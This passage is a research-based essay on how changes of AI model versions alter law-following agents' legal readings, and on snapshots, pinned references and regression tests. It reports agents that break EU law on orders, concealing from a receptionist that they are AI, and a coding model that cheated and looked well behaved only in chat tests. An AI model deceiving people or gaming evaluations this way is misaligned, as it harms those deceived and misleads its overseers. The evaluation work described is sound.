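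If the same is true of statutes as of those marking rules, a company that changes vendors may often get the same reading, even where the text is silent. That would reduce drift, but it could also hide minority views. A lawyer who holds such a view can keep arguing for it and may one day persuade a court, but if none of the 26 models ever took it, the view would seem not to exist. A second vendor's model would also be a poor check on the first if both had learned the same mistake from similar training.

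Models can also classify a document the same way but identify different content in it. For *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues gave commercial models the same checklist for analysing 91 model policies, then tested the pattern they found on 883 more documents about AI governance. The models had to divide weight among five themes, such as national security and civil rights. Grok put more than 70 per cent of the weight on a single theme, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise several goals in one policy. All three classified a US rule on exporting AI technology as a national security document, but Grok missed its provisions on cybersecurity and audits.

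Carvão and colleagues do not claim to know whether training, product design, hidden instructions or run-to-run variation caused the differences, and they expect that updates could narrow or widen them. They also measured emphasis, not whether a term covers a set of facts. But emphasis could decide the case when an agent uses a statute's purpose to interpret a doubtful word. If the town's ordinance had a preamble about both safety and noise, a model that picked up only the noise would be more likely to read the ordinance as allowing a quiet electric bicycle.

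### When models agree about the rule and act differently

Rizner, in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, describes a 2025 experiment with five models and 158,388 decisions. Each model had to advise someone who could break a contract for a better offer and still pay full compensation to the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 per cent of the time. Every model correctly calculated the point at which a breach became profitable, and Rizner suggests that the models differ in the norms that guide their advice.

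In Rizner's experiment, an instruction to act as the client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 recommend a breach more often, by 24.4 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro less often, by 21.0. It made no difference to GPT-5. So the difference between two vendors' models can depend on a sentence in the prompt that is unrelated to the facts. Rizner works for a legal software company, and advising on whether to keep a promise is not interpretation. But the experiment shows how two agents could read the law the same way and still differ in their operative constraint.

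The widest test of that constraint comes from the Aithos Foundation, which puts agents in simulated businesses where they can send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. Each scenario includes an order that might ordinarily be harmless but would, in context, breach the EU's AI Act or data protection law. In one, an executive tells the agent to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI system. Across 18 leading models in 2026, legal compliance ranged from 14 to 56 per cent.

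The foundation then told the agents to follow EU law and gave them the relevant text and worked examples of the breaches to avoid. According to its post *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, average compliance rose from 31 to 44 per cent, and the best model reached about 70 per cent. Vendors differed even more when the foundation checked agents against their own makers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 took an action its maker forbids in 2 per cent of runs, and Grok 4.3 did so in 79 per cent.

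A reader of the post objected that its title is misleading, because in these tests the business orders the illegal act while also telling the agent to obey the law. The complaint is fair, although a law-following agent has to refuse such orders. The tests do not show that the models misread the statutes. An agent that was given the text of the rule and still hid from the receptionist that it was an AI may have understood the rule and followed the executive anyway.

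The vendors' ranking also changed with the prompt. Gemini 3.1 rose from ninth place to fourth when the instructions spelled out the law, so a company that chose its vendor from the first ranking might have picked the wrong one for an agent that is always given the statute.

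## Whether a reading can be held still by freezing the model or its references

The delivery company wants its couriers to keep to the same route until the law changes, whichever model its agent runs on. It could freeze the model by staying on version A, or it could let the model change and write down the reading of "vehicle" that every version has to use.

### How long a snapshot lasts

A company that rents a model sends each question to the provider's computers, along with the name of the model it wants. The provider points some of these names to a newer model from time to time. *Auditing a Moving Target*, which examines the public documents of six providers and hosts, found names like this at four of them. Mistral warns that people who use one may get changes without notice. The alternative is a snapshot, a model version with a dated name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, that the provider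 promises to keep unchanged for as long as it offers it. If version A is available as a snapshot, the company can ask for it by its dated name and won't be switched to version B unexpectedly.

Snapshots are short-lived by legal standards. According to OpenAI's published retirement list, the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 shuts down in December 2026, after 16 months. The GPT-4.1 snapshot will have lasted 21 months, and the older of two GPT-4o snapshots will have lasted 29. A variant that a customer has trained shuts down on the same day as the model it is based on. A park ordinance can easily stay in force for fifty years, and at that rate a company relying on these snapshots would have to change models between twenty and forty times.

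A provider can also give less warning than its own policy requires. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for models on general release, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. On 14 October 2026 it announced, without giving a reason, that the GPT-4.1 snapshot would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Mistral also gave three months' notice for a model that should have had six. Google states no minimum for its stable versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page sets a minimum of 60 days, though in an older version the company promised at least six months. Companies can edit pages like these whenever they choose. *Auditing a Moving Target* found no public contract that guaranteed a particular model would stay stable, though large customers may negotiate better terms.

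Providers also differ in how they handle requests to a retired model. At Anthropic, those requests fail, so the delivery agent would stop working and somebody would have to choose a replacement model. Google instead sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 8 October 2026, and announced the switch in a changelog. An agent that still used the old name would have gone on planning routes with a new model's reading of the law. The company might lose a morning's deliveries if requests fail, but failure is safer because it can't change a route without anyone noticing.

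Customers may still be able to use a model after its provider shuts it down, but a company could not rely on this for legal compliance. OpenAI says that developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers produced by training that determine a model's answers, and hopes to make past models available again one day.

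### Silent change behind a dated name

A snapshot protects the company from replacement for as long as it lasts. It gives weaker protection from silent change, in which the provider alters how it serves a model while the name stays the same. New infrastructure, a new safety filter or a new default setting can each affect the answers. (*Auditing a Moving Target* calls silent change "version drift" and replacement "product drift". Either can cause version drift in the broader sense of a changed reading of unchanged law.)

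Four of the six firms offer fixed versions, but only Anthropic promises without restrictions that they will stay the same. Even that promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. *Auditing a Moving Target* reports that OpenAI acknowledges reconfiguring its servers several times a year, and that the same model may then answer differently. In July 2026 Anthropic returned its Fable 5 model to service with the same weights and a new safety filter. A new filter could change what a law-following agent refuses to do even if the model's reading of every statute stayed the same.

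*Auditing a Moving Target* also tested one snapshot of GPT-4.1 twice. The model received a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The model answered 5,400 prompts in September 2025 and the same 5,400, byte for byte, in September 2026. Taken together, the nine effects in the test changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The extra money for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a premium for French names over white American ones disappeared. A repeat five weeks after the second round detected no further change.

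This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Under the stricter of two tests, the overall pattern had clearly changed, but no single effect had. The records from 2025 don't show which model answered, so OpenAI may have changed how it served GPT-4.1 or served something else under that name. The delivery company should be a little reassured that GPT-4.1 chose to invest in all 10,800 cases, so only the amounts changed, not its yes-or-no decision. In a law-following agent, a shift of that size would probably matter only in borderline cases, such as the cargo bicycle.

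### Keeping a copy of an open-weight model

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids both problems, because nobody else can retire the model or change how it runs. It has to keep its own copy, though, because hosting companies withdraw open-weight models too. Snowflake, a data company that also hosts models for its customers, scheduled OpenAI's two open-weight models for withdrawal on 1 May 2026, and requests naming them will fail after that date, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. DeepSeek-V3.1, another open-weight model, was dropped from one host's standard service the same month, which is why *Auditing a Moving Target* could not test it again in the same way.

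The company should also keep the software and settings it runs the model with, since changes to these can affect answers on its own machines as they do at a provider. Version A could then go on reading "vehicle" the same way for decades, although its answers will still vary by chance from run to run.

### What a frozen model misses

A frozen model also goes out of date, because it learns no new law after its training ends. If the state's highest court rules next spring that cargo bicycles are not vehicles, version A will keep sending couriers around the park until someone gives it the ruling. The longer the company keeps the model, the more rulings and amendments its training won't cover.

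John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested how three AI systems handled a change in Indian contract law. Under a remedy called specific performance, a court can sometimes order a party that broke a contract to do what it promised instead of only paying compensation. Indian judges used to have discretion over whether to order it, but a 2018 amendment requires them to, with some exceptions. John and colleagues wrote 60 short disputes, ten of them about specific performance and the amended law, and removed names and other identifying details. In early 2026 they put the disputes to ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, to Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and to Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers.

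ChatGPT was right on 46 of the 50 disputes about older doctrine, Perplexity on 40 and Meta AI on 36. On the ten disputes about the amendments, they were right seven, six and five times respectively. Ten questions are too few to measure the gap precisely, and it may be partly because the amendment questions were harder. On the hardest group of older questions, ten disputes about damages and enforcement, each system got only one more right than it did on the amendments.

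The audit also doesn't show directly what happens when a model's training ends before the law changes. The amendment was more than seven years old, and John and colleagues think all three systems had access to it. They suggest that the much larger number of older judgments outweighed it, though they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm this. If they are right, updating the model won't reliably fix the problem either, since a newer version may have been trained on the amendment and still answer from the old law.

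Web search didn't always help either. In one dispute, a buyer hired someone else to finish the job after the seller broke the contract, then claimed the cost. The amended Act requires at least 30 days' written notice first. Perplexity's answer omitted this requirement and included a made-up seven-day period to fix the breach. An agent that has to apply the current rule needs to be given the official text and told to use it.

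### What a pinned entry for "vehicle" would hold

A pinned reference is a dated written source that the agent must use for a term until someone with authority replaces it. It could be a definition, a ruling or a piece of official guidance, and the company could gather several of these into one entry for each term. The agent's software would then add the entry to the prompt whenever the term came up, so that version B would start from the same page as version A. For the park ordinance, an entry might look like this, with invented details:

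| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Text in force | "No vehicles in the park" |
| Dates | In force since 1 May 1960; last checked 2 November 2026 |
| Definition | None in the ordinance. Town attorney's guidance: "any wheeled conveyance with a motor" |
| Binding rulings | Golf carts are vehicles (state appeal court). No ruling on cargo bicycles |
| Decided examples | Covered: motorcycles, electric cargo bicycles. Not covered: prams, wheelchairs |
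| Who may amend | The town attorney for the guidance; the company's lawyer for the examples |
| Log | Every change, with its date, its author and the reason |

The entry separates sources by legal weight. The ordinance and the court ruling bind the company. The guidance is an official's opinion, and the examples are the company's own cautious reading until a court decides. If the entry mixed them, the agent might treat a private lawyer's view as law, or drop a binding ruling because a newer note contradicted it.

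Each ruling also needs a note of whether it still stands. In 2022 India's Supreme Court held that the 2018 amendment did not apply to earlier contracts. The court recalled that judgment in late 2024, which left the question unsettled. An entry that recorded only the 2022 result would have been wrong from then on. Meta AI made much the same mistake in the audit when it treated the question as settled and rated its confidence ten out of ten.

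### The precedent of incorporation by reference

American regulators already pin references in this way. A federal agency can make a private technical standard binding, such as an engineering society's boiler code, by referring to it in a regulation instead of reprinting it. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, and Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the conditions. The regulation has to give the standard's title, date and edition and say where people can read it, and the Director of the Federal Register has to approve. The approval covers only that edition, so a revised edition has no force under the regulation until the agency amends the regulation and publishes notice of the change.

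Without this limit, a private society could change federal law by publishing a new edition. The same limit makes sense for a model update. Even if a new version is better in every respect, the company can still insist that the entry for "vehicle" stay as it is until someone entitled to change it does.

Regulators know well that a pinned edition stays binding until the agency amends its rule, even if engineers replaced that edition because they had found a fault in it. A pinned entry can become outdated in the same way, so it needs a review date. As the Supreme Court recognised in *New Prime*, some statutes refer to an outside body of law as it changes over time. An entry that permanently fixed one edition would misstate the law under those statutes, so each entry should record whether its references are fixed or moving.

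### Retrieving the text in force on the right date

Sometimes an older version of a law applies. An agent that prepares last year's tax return generally needs last year's rules, although a courier who sets off today has to obey today's ordinance. To find the older rules, the agent has to know when each provision started and stopped applying. That can be hard to tell from the provision itself, since a later law may repeal it by implication, without naming it.

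EUR-Lex, the official database of European Union law, records many connections between acts, such as when one repeals, corrects or extends the validity of another. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, used these records to build 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how pairs of EU acts affect each other. Seven models got between 43.7 and 70.5 per cent right from memory, and between 68.0 and 97.5 per cent with the two acts in the prompt. OpenAI's larger open-weight model rose from 62.6 to 92.5 per cent, five points behind the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company that freezes an open model may therefore lose little accuracy on such questions, provided it supplies the right text.

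This test did not cover finding the right text, because the models received the correct pair of acts each time, and another model wrote the questions. Even with the correct acts, the weakest model, Llama-3.1 8B, was right about repeals by implication only 62.1 per cent of the time, against 98.8 per cent for Gemini. Where an official database can be searched by date, it is safer for the agent's software to fetch the version in force on the relevant day than to let the model judge which of several texts still applies.

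Molfetta and colleagues then altered the acts so that they pointed to a wrong answer, for example by changing an effective date or an exception. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but they rarely did. Accuracy fell to between 13.4 and 31.8 per cent, and six of the seven models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, altering a fifth of the text cut accuracy from 88.4 to 35.7 per cent.

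A pinned reference works as the company intends only if each new version follows the entry, even where its training suggests a different reading. But a wrong date or a missing exception in the entry would then mislead every version, and comparing versions would not reveal the error. So a named person should check each change to the entry before any agent uses it, and the log should make it easy to restore an earlier entry.

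### The entry is also made of words

Pinning an entry may not prevent drift, because version B still has to read the entry, just as it had to read the ordinance. If the guidance says "any wheeled conveyance with a motor", version A may apply it to a cargo bicycle because the bicycle has a motor, while version B may not because the rider still has to pedal. The drift would then be in how the company's agent reads the guidance instead of the ordinance.

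*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much room written rules can leave for interpretation. The researchers asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. After they told it about a deadly virus and a lockdown outside, the model locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. When it was told that some time had passed, it let the couple out on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

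The main study by He and colleagues comes closest to testing pinned wording. It adapted 56 rules from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models, then had five open-weight models judge whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. One of the worst was a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", on which at least one model dissented in over 85 per cent of conversations.

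He and colleagues then tried to reduce the disagreement by prescribing a method of interpretation. For the five most disputed rules and a full set of 5,000 conversations, they gave all five models the same instruction, such as to read the rule narrowly or to read it broadly in light of its purpose. They tried twelve instructions, most of them based on the canons that judges use. They measured disagreement by entropy, which equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) when a share *p* of the interpreters say that a reply complies. It is zero when they all agree and one when they split evenly.

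For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models were given no method. How much a method helped depended on the rule. Many of the twelve methods reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it over the rule about humanity's benefit. It could therefore be useful for an entry for "vehicle" to specify a method, though the company would have to find out which one works for that word.

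In a further experiment, He and colleagues had one model play twelve interpreters, each with a different method, while a smaller model proposed new wordings for the five rules that divided the interpreters most. Average entropy over the 5,000 conversations had been between 0.27 and 0.41, where 0.41 corresponds to an eleven-to-one split among the interpreters. The best rewrites lowered it to between 0.02 and 0.10.

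Some of that agreement probably came from making the rules less demanding. For example, a rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that they must not "promote or condone" it. A reply about a pasta recipe clearly passes the new rule, but interpreters could disagree about whether it passes the old one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen rewrites saw no substantial shift in meaning, but He and colleagues accept that greater agreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended. The delivery company could not use the method on the ordinance, since only the council can reword it. The company could use it on the entry, but a tidier definition might lead every version to agree on something the ordinance doesn't say.

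These results are not yet evidence about statutes. A statutory term like "vehicle" is much more definite than "humanity's benefit", and statutes come with definitions and rulings that the constitution's rules lack. The models judged chatbot replies, many of which may have had little to do with the rule being applied. The panel included two generations each of the Qwen and Gemma models, but the main disagreement figures pool all five models, so they don't measure the effect of replacing one version with the next. The rewriting test had one model imitate twelve readers, and these may agree with each other more easily than twelve different models would.

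In Molfetta and colleagues' figures, the gap between the best and worst of the seven models stayed close to 30 points whether or not they were given the acts. Among the five strongest, giving them the acts narrowed the gap from about 20 points to 11. A shared text therefore seems to remove a good part of the disagreement among capable models, but not all of it.

*Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a blog post by Nadeem, He and colleagues about their study, lists precedent among the tools that legal systems use to manage ambiguity. Their experiments did not test precedent, but it may be the best answer to the objection. A model has to interpret a definition for every new object, but given a decided example such as "electric cargo bicycles are covered", version B only has to recognise that the courier is riding one. The company could even have ordinary software do this, by looking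 up each courier's bicycle in the fleet register and closing the park path to the listed types. Model updates would then not change how the rule is applied.

New objects, such as a pedal bicycle that tows a motorised trailer, will still raise new questions. When two versions disagree about one, someone can decide the question and add the decision to the entry, so later versions will not have to work it out again.

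The work this takes limits how far the remedy can go. A company that wrote an entry for every term in every statute its agent might encounter would be doing much of the translation that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid, and would have to keep it current. Companies will more likely pin only the few terms that their agents encounter every day or that would be serious to get wrong. An agent's reading of the other terms will still depend on which model it is running.

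## Testing a new model version for changed legal readings

The delivery company can catch many changed readings early, whether or not a term has a pinned entry, by asking version B a fixed set of legal questions while the agent still runs on version A. Software engineers call this a regression test. They rerun the same checks after every change to a program to find anything that has stopped working.

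In ordinary software, a new failure usually means someone introduced a bug. Neural networks are harder to test this way because, as *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) points out, engineers can't interpret them or split them into functions to check one at a time. Researchers instead compare the old and new models' answers item by item. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, calls an item a "negative flip" if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong, and a "positive flip" if the reverse happens.

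In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) applied regression testing to models that companies rent. They had five versions of GPT-3.5 label online comments as toxic or not, and treated each of the ten pairs of versions as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9 per cent of answers went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy rose, the new model almost always mislabelled some comments that the old one had labelled correctly.

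Because there are so many flips, Ma and colleagues think it is hopeless to treat each one as a failure, and would instead compare scores for groups of similar items. That works for a thousand low-stakes questions. But when a single misreading could lead the agent to break the law, a lawyer should look at every flip, which is practical only if the company has chosen its questions carefully.

### Choosing provisions and writing the cases

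The company chooses which provisions to test by the harm a misreading would do. Its lawyer lists the provisions the agent applies and asks what would happen if the agent misread each one and nobody noticed for a month. Misreading the park ordinance could put 200 trips a day on a footpath, and misreading the rule on how long a courier may work without a break could lead to a serious accident. The company can leave out the rule on the layout of delivery receipts, because a mistake there would hardly matter.

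For each provision that stays in, the lawyer writes some clear cases, such as whether a motorcycle is a vehicle, because an update can change answers that look settled as well as close calls. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 63.8 per cent of the negative flips were on items where the model gave the same answer every time they repeated the question.

Borderline cases work best in sets that differ by one fact. For example, the courier rides the cargo bicycle through the park in one case, pushes it in another, and rides it with the motor switched off in a third. If version B changes its answer in only one of these cases, the reviewer learns which fact now affects its answer.

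Padye (2024), in *AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods*, borrows techniques from software testing for writing such cases. One is to alter the rule slightly and look for facts on which the real and altered rules give different results. For the park ordinance, the lawyer might imagine that the text said "No motor vehicles". Both texts give the same result for cars and prams, but different results for a horse-drawn carriage. A test without the carriage would therefore miss a model that had started to read "vehicle" as "motor vehicle".

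Padye also suggests checking relations between answers. He asked a 2024 model, Claude 3 Opus, whether a tax deduction that rises with inflation could ever fall from one year to the next, and it said no. But when he had the model calculate the deduction for pairs of years with made-up inflation figures, the results showed that falling prices could lower it from $14,600 to $14,500. Under the park rule, a model that counts a bicycle with a small motor as a vehicle should also count the same bicycle with a bigger one. The company can test that without knowing whether either bicycle is a vehicle. Padye limits his proposal to rules with clear terms, but this kind of check seems at least as useful for ambiguous terms, because it needs no expected answer.

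The suite also needs questions that a recent ruling or amendment has settled. When the agent's software supplies the text of the new law, these questions show whether the agent applies it or relies on what the model learned in training.

For each question, the lawyer records the expected answer, the authority for it, the date of the legal text and the date of the last check. If a pinned reference exists, it can supply most of this. If no authority settles the question, the lawyer marks it as open instead of guessing.

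### Why expected answers need dates

Few published legal benchmarks keep track of statute versions. In *NitiBench+*, a test of Thai law, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Forty-four cite statutes in their reference answers, at least in part. Nine record which version of the statute the answer relies on, and none grades a model on using the right version.

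An answer key without dates gradually becomes wrong as the law changes, and nobody notices. Akarajaradwong and colleagues rechecked their earlier benchmark, whose main part has 3,729 questions and uses statute texts from 2024. Two years later, 2.3 per cent of its citations no longer matched the law, including one to the section on the age of marriage. If the same proportion of a 200-item test suite expired, four or five expected answers would be wrong, enough to change the verdict on an update.

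The researchers also tested how using the wrong text affects a model's answers. They gave thirteen open-weight models the facts of decided cases, with either the statute text in force on the day of the decision or today's text. A panel of three other models marked the answers out of ten by the rules of the Thai bar exam. Using today's text lowered scores by an average of 0.25 points where the legislature had since amended the law, and by 0.79 where it had repealed the law.

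On amended law, scores fell by 0.45 points on the 428 items where the amendment changed a rule and did not fall on the 331 items where it changed only the wording. One wording change replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a section on dividing property after divorce, and the property is still split equally. By contrast, the 1999 text of a social security law left siblings off the list of people who could inherit a lump sum, and the 2015 text added them. A model that applies today's text to a case from 2014 will answer that a sister can inherit, though the court ruled that she couldn't.

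When the council amends the park ordinance, the lawyer has to judge whether the rule has changed or only its wording, and correct the expected answers that depend on it. Recording the section number is not enough, because in the Thai experiment the models' score for citing the right sections hardly changed when they had read the wrong version.

### Running the old version against itself

Before comparing the versions, the company needs to know how often version A gives different answers to the same question. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University makes this the first step in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October 2026. His instrument measures changes in a model's "disposition", or stable tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. In his null test, each model answers every question twice, and any difference between the two rounds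 is noise. He ran the test on 40 configurations of two small models. On one group of questions, only two configurations showed a difference large enough to look real, about as many as expected by chance.

Kaplan also calculates the smallest change that his test would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. Detecting a change half that size equally reliably would take four times as many questions. Rewording old questions helps much less than adding new ones, because a model tends to answer the rewordings alike. Each question in his two main groups had six wordings, drafted by another model, but he counted the six as one item when he calculated his margins of error.

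Running each version once is a poor way to judge whether the answer to an individual item has changed. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 of them on law, ten times each. For one pair, he also compared single answers taken at the most repeatable setting. This comparison missed 42 per cent of the items on which the ten runs showed a reliable change, and a quarter of the changes it did find were noise. He found that three runs per item would be fairly reliable.

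In Cacioli's other pair, Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 across all subjects but got worse on more law questions than it improved on. Someone who chooses a legal model by its overall score could miss a decline like this. The evidence for the decline is weaker than it sounds, though, because the total number of items on which Qwen 3 got worse was within the range that chance could produce.

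During the comparison, the company should keep everything except the model the same, including the agent's instructions, the legal texts and the reasoning setting. If it wants to rewrite the instructions for version B, it should test the rewrite separately. Ma and colleagues found that one update lowered accuracy by 9.6 per cent with one prompt and raised it by 5.1 per cent with another. The company should also store every answer from every run. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, recommends keeping every verdict that a summary is based on, and treats a newly failing item as "a signal to inspect, not proof of a fault".

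### An invented example with 200 items

In this invented example, the company's suite has 200 yes-or-no questions about whether a rule covers certain facts. Version A gets 170 right. Version B gets 14 of those wrong but corrects 6 of version A's mistakes, so it gets 162 right.

| | Version B right | Version B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A right | 156 | 14 | 170 |
| Version A wrong | 6 | 24 | 30 |
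| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

Accuracy has fallen from 85 to 81 per cent, a net loss of eight correct readings, but 20 readings, or one in ten, have changed. The negative flip rate is 7 per cent if the 14 negative flips are divided by all 200 items, as *Positive-Congruent Training* does, and 8.2 per cent if they are divided by the 170 that version A got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the second definition, so a company that compares its rate with a published one needs to check which definition the published rate uses.

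To check whether version B is really worse, the company can use McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains concisely. The test excludes the 180 items that both versions got right or both got wrong, because they don't favour either version. It then assumes that the update was as likely to fix an answer as to break one, so each of the 20 flips is like a fair coin toss. The test calculates how often 20 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6.

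Twenty tosses have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences, and 60,460 of them (5.8 per cent) contain 14 or more heads. Counting equally uneven results in the other direction doubles this, giving a *p*-value of about 0.12. An update that did no net harm would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about 12 per cent of the time. By the usual standard of 0.05, the company has not shown that version B is worse. A split of 15 to 5 would have met that standard, with a *p*-value of 0.04.

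The result also doesn't show that version B is as good as version A, because the four-point fall in accuracy could well be real and the suite is too small to confirm it. The standard error of the change is about 2.2 percentage points, so by Kaplan's formula a suite of this size would reliably detect only changes of about 6 points or more. If the company doubled the suite to 400 items and saw the same proportions, with 28 negative flips and 12 corrections, the *p*-value would be about 0.02.

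The repeated runs help answer a separate question, whether the update changed the readings at all. Suppose the company ran version A twice and its answers differed on 6 of the 200 items. Chance alone can change about 6 answers, so 20 looks like too many to be chance. To check, the company can compare three answers to each item: version A's original answer, its answer on the rerun, and version B's answer. If the update had no effect, version B's answer would be the odd one out about as often as the rerun's.

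Version B differs from the original run on 20 items, while the rerun differs from it on only 6. Some items may be in both groups, because the original answer may have been the unusual one. If the company sets those items aside and repeats the coin-toss calculation on the rest, the *p*-value is below 0.01 however many items overlap. The company therefore has strong evidence that version B reads the law differently, but only weak evidence that it reads it worse.

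If version B is about as variable as version A, the reruns also suggest that roughly 6 of the 20 flips are due to chance. Those 6 should split about evenly between new errors and corrections, so the update itself may be responsible for about 11 errors and 3 corrections. That looks worse for version B than the observed 14 errors and 6 corrections. But the company doesn't know which flips were due to chance, so it can't subtract them and test the rest. It has to run all 200 items several more times on both versions. Ten runs each would take 4,000 short questions, less than a tenth of the number that Engel and McAdams put to GPT-3.5 for about fifty dollars.

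### Sorting the flips by cause

The figures so far assume that the expected answers are right, but a negative flip only means that version B disagrees with the answer key. A lawyer now reads each flip, preferably without being told which version gave which answer, and decides what explains it. In the example, suppose the reruns confirmed all 20 flips, and the lawyer sorted them like this:

| Cause | Negative flips | Positive flips | What the company does |
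|---|---|---|---|
| New law requires the new answer | 3 | 0 | Correct the expected answer |
| Correction of an old mistake | 0 | 6 | Accept the new answer and check what the agent did under the old one |
| Error | 9 | 0 | Keep version B away from the provision until someone fixes the problem |
| Genuinely open | 2 | 0 | Send the question to a lawyer and leave the item out of the score |

Version B was right on three of the negative flips. A court had ruled since the lawyer last checked those items, so the expected answers were out of date, and version B gave the answer the ruling requires. On two more, the lawyer found that the authority in the suite didn't settle the question. With three items corrected and two removed, each version has 165 right out of 198, with nine flips in each direction, so version B no longer appears worse.

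This reversal depends on invented numbers, but a real suite could easily produce one. Because the lawyer has looked only at the flips, the procedure can miss an item where the law has changed but both versions still give the old answer, which the suite counts as right. A company under pressure to install the update might also look for excuses for the negative flips and leave the positive ones unexamined. The lawyer should therefore recheck the dates on the whole suite before the test and review flips in both directions by the same standard.

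### Approving, blocking or referring the update

An update can be unsafe even when both versions score the same. Version B misreads nine items that version A read correctly, and its corrections on other provisions don't help someone hurt by one of those errors. The company should decide before the test which errors would block the update, because it will be tempted to relax the standard after seeing the results. It might block version B for any confirmed error that would lead the agent to break the law or endanger someone. If the errors only made the agent stricter than the law requires, as when a courier takes a longer route, the company could approve the update and correct them later.

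When the remaining flips are open questions, the company refers them to a lawyer or official before switching. The cargo bicycle would probably be one of these. Version B's new reading may be defensible, but a person should decide whether to send couriers through the park.

A new version can be approved for some provisions and not others. The software could use version B for most questions and keep sending those about the park ordinance to version A, for as long as the provider offers it. Sheng and Lu tried a similar split, but they chose which questions to send to the old model by predicting which answers the new model would get wrong. They studied six updates of open-weight models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and compared several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer or a large change in the model's internal calculations. No single sign worked best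 for every task and every update.

They then sent the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. This helps only if the old model corrects more of the new model's answers than it spoils. Only one of the updates they discuss in detail showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points. For legal work, it therefore seems safer to choose the provisions by hand, using the errors the test found, than to rely on an automatic warning.

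A company that controls its own model could also try to prevent flips in training. *FlipGuard* (2024) surveys methods for this, such as combining the predictions of the old and new models. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an add-on that makes the new model more compatible with the old one, which according to Cacioli reduced negative flips by up to 40 per cent. But keeping the new model close to the old one could also preserve the old one's legal mistakes. Most companies rent their models, so they can't use these methods.

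### Testing what the agent does

So far the suite contains only questions. A law-following agent also plans routes, sends messages and refuses orders, and it may act differently from what its answers suggest. In the Aithos Foundation's tests of EU law, some agents had the text of a rule and still broke it on an executive's orders. Kaplan cites an experiment on a model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its behaviour look good in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

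For each high-harm provision, the company should give the whole agent a realistic job in a simulated dispatch system. For example, an order arrives for an address on the far side of the park, the courier has a cargo bicycle, and a dispatcher writes that the customer is in a hurry. The test records the route and whether the agent refused the order or asked for a lawyer. It may show a change in behavior even if both versions call the bicycle a vehicle, perhaps because version B tolerates slightly more legal risk.

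Ordinary software can check whether a route crosses the park, but judging a message is harder. If a dispatcher asks the agent to tell a customer something misleading, someone has to decide whether the agent's reply amounts to a refusal. With thousands of replies, the company will probably use another model as the judge. That judge will make mistakes, but Kaplan argues that many of them cancel out if the same judge marks both versions. For example, if it wrongly marks one refusal in twenty as obedience, it lowers both versions' scores by about the same amount, and the difference between them stays roughly right.

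Kaplan acknowledges that the judge's errors cancel only if they are the same for both versions. If version B phrases its refusals so politely that the judge classifies them as agreement, the results will show a change in conduct when only the style has changed. The judge also can't detect a change that falls entirely in its blind spot. In the comparisons Kaplan analysed, though, his judge's errors accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the models he was testing. He concludes that adding questions would improve the measurement more than improving the judge.

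Keeping the judge fixed also means not updating it during a comparison. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. One model became more lenient. Another, Mistral Small, gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score after its update, although its comments on each were different. If the delivery company switched to a more lenient judge when it tested version B, the new agent could appear more law-abiding than the old one even if both behaved the same way.

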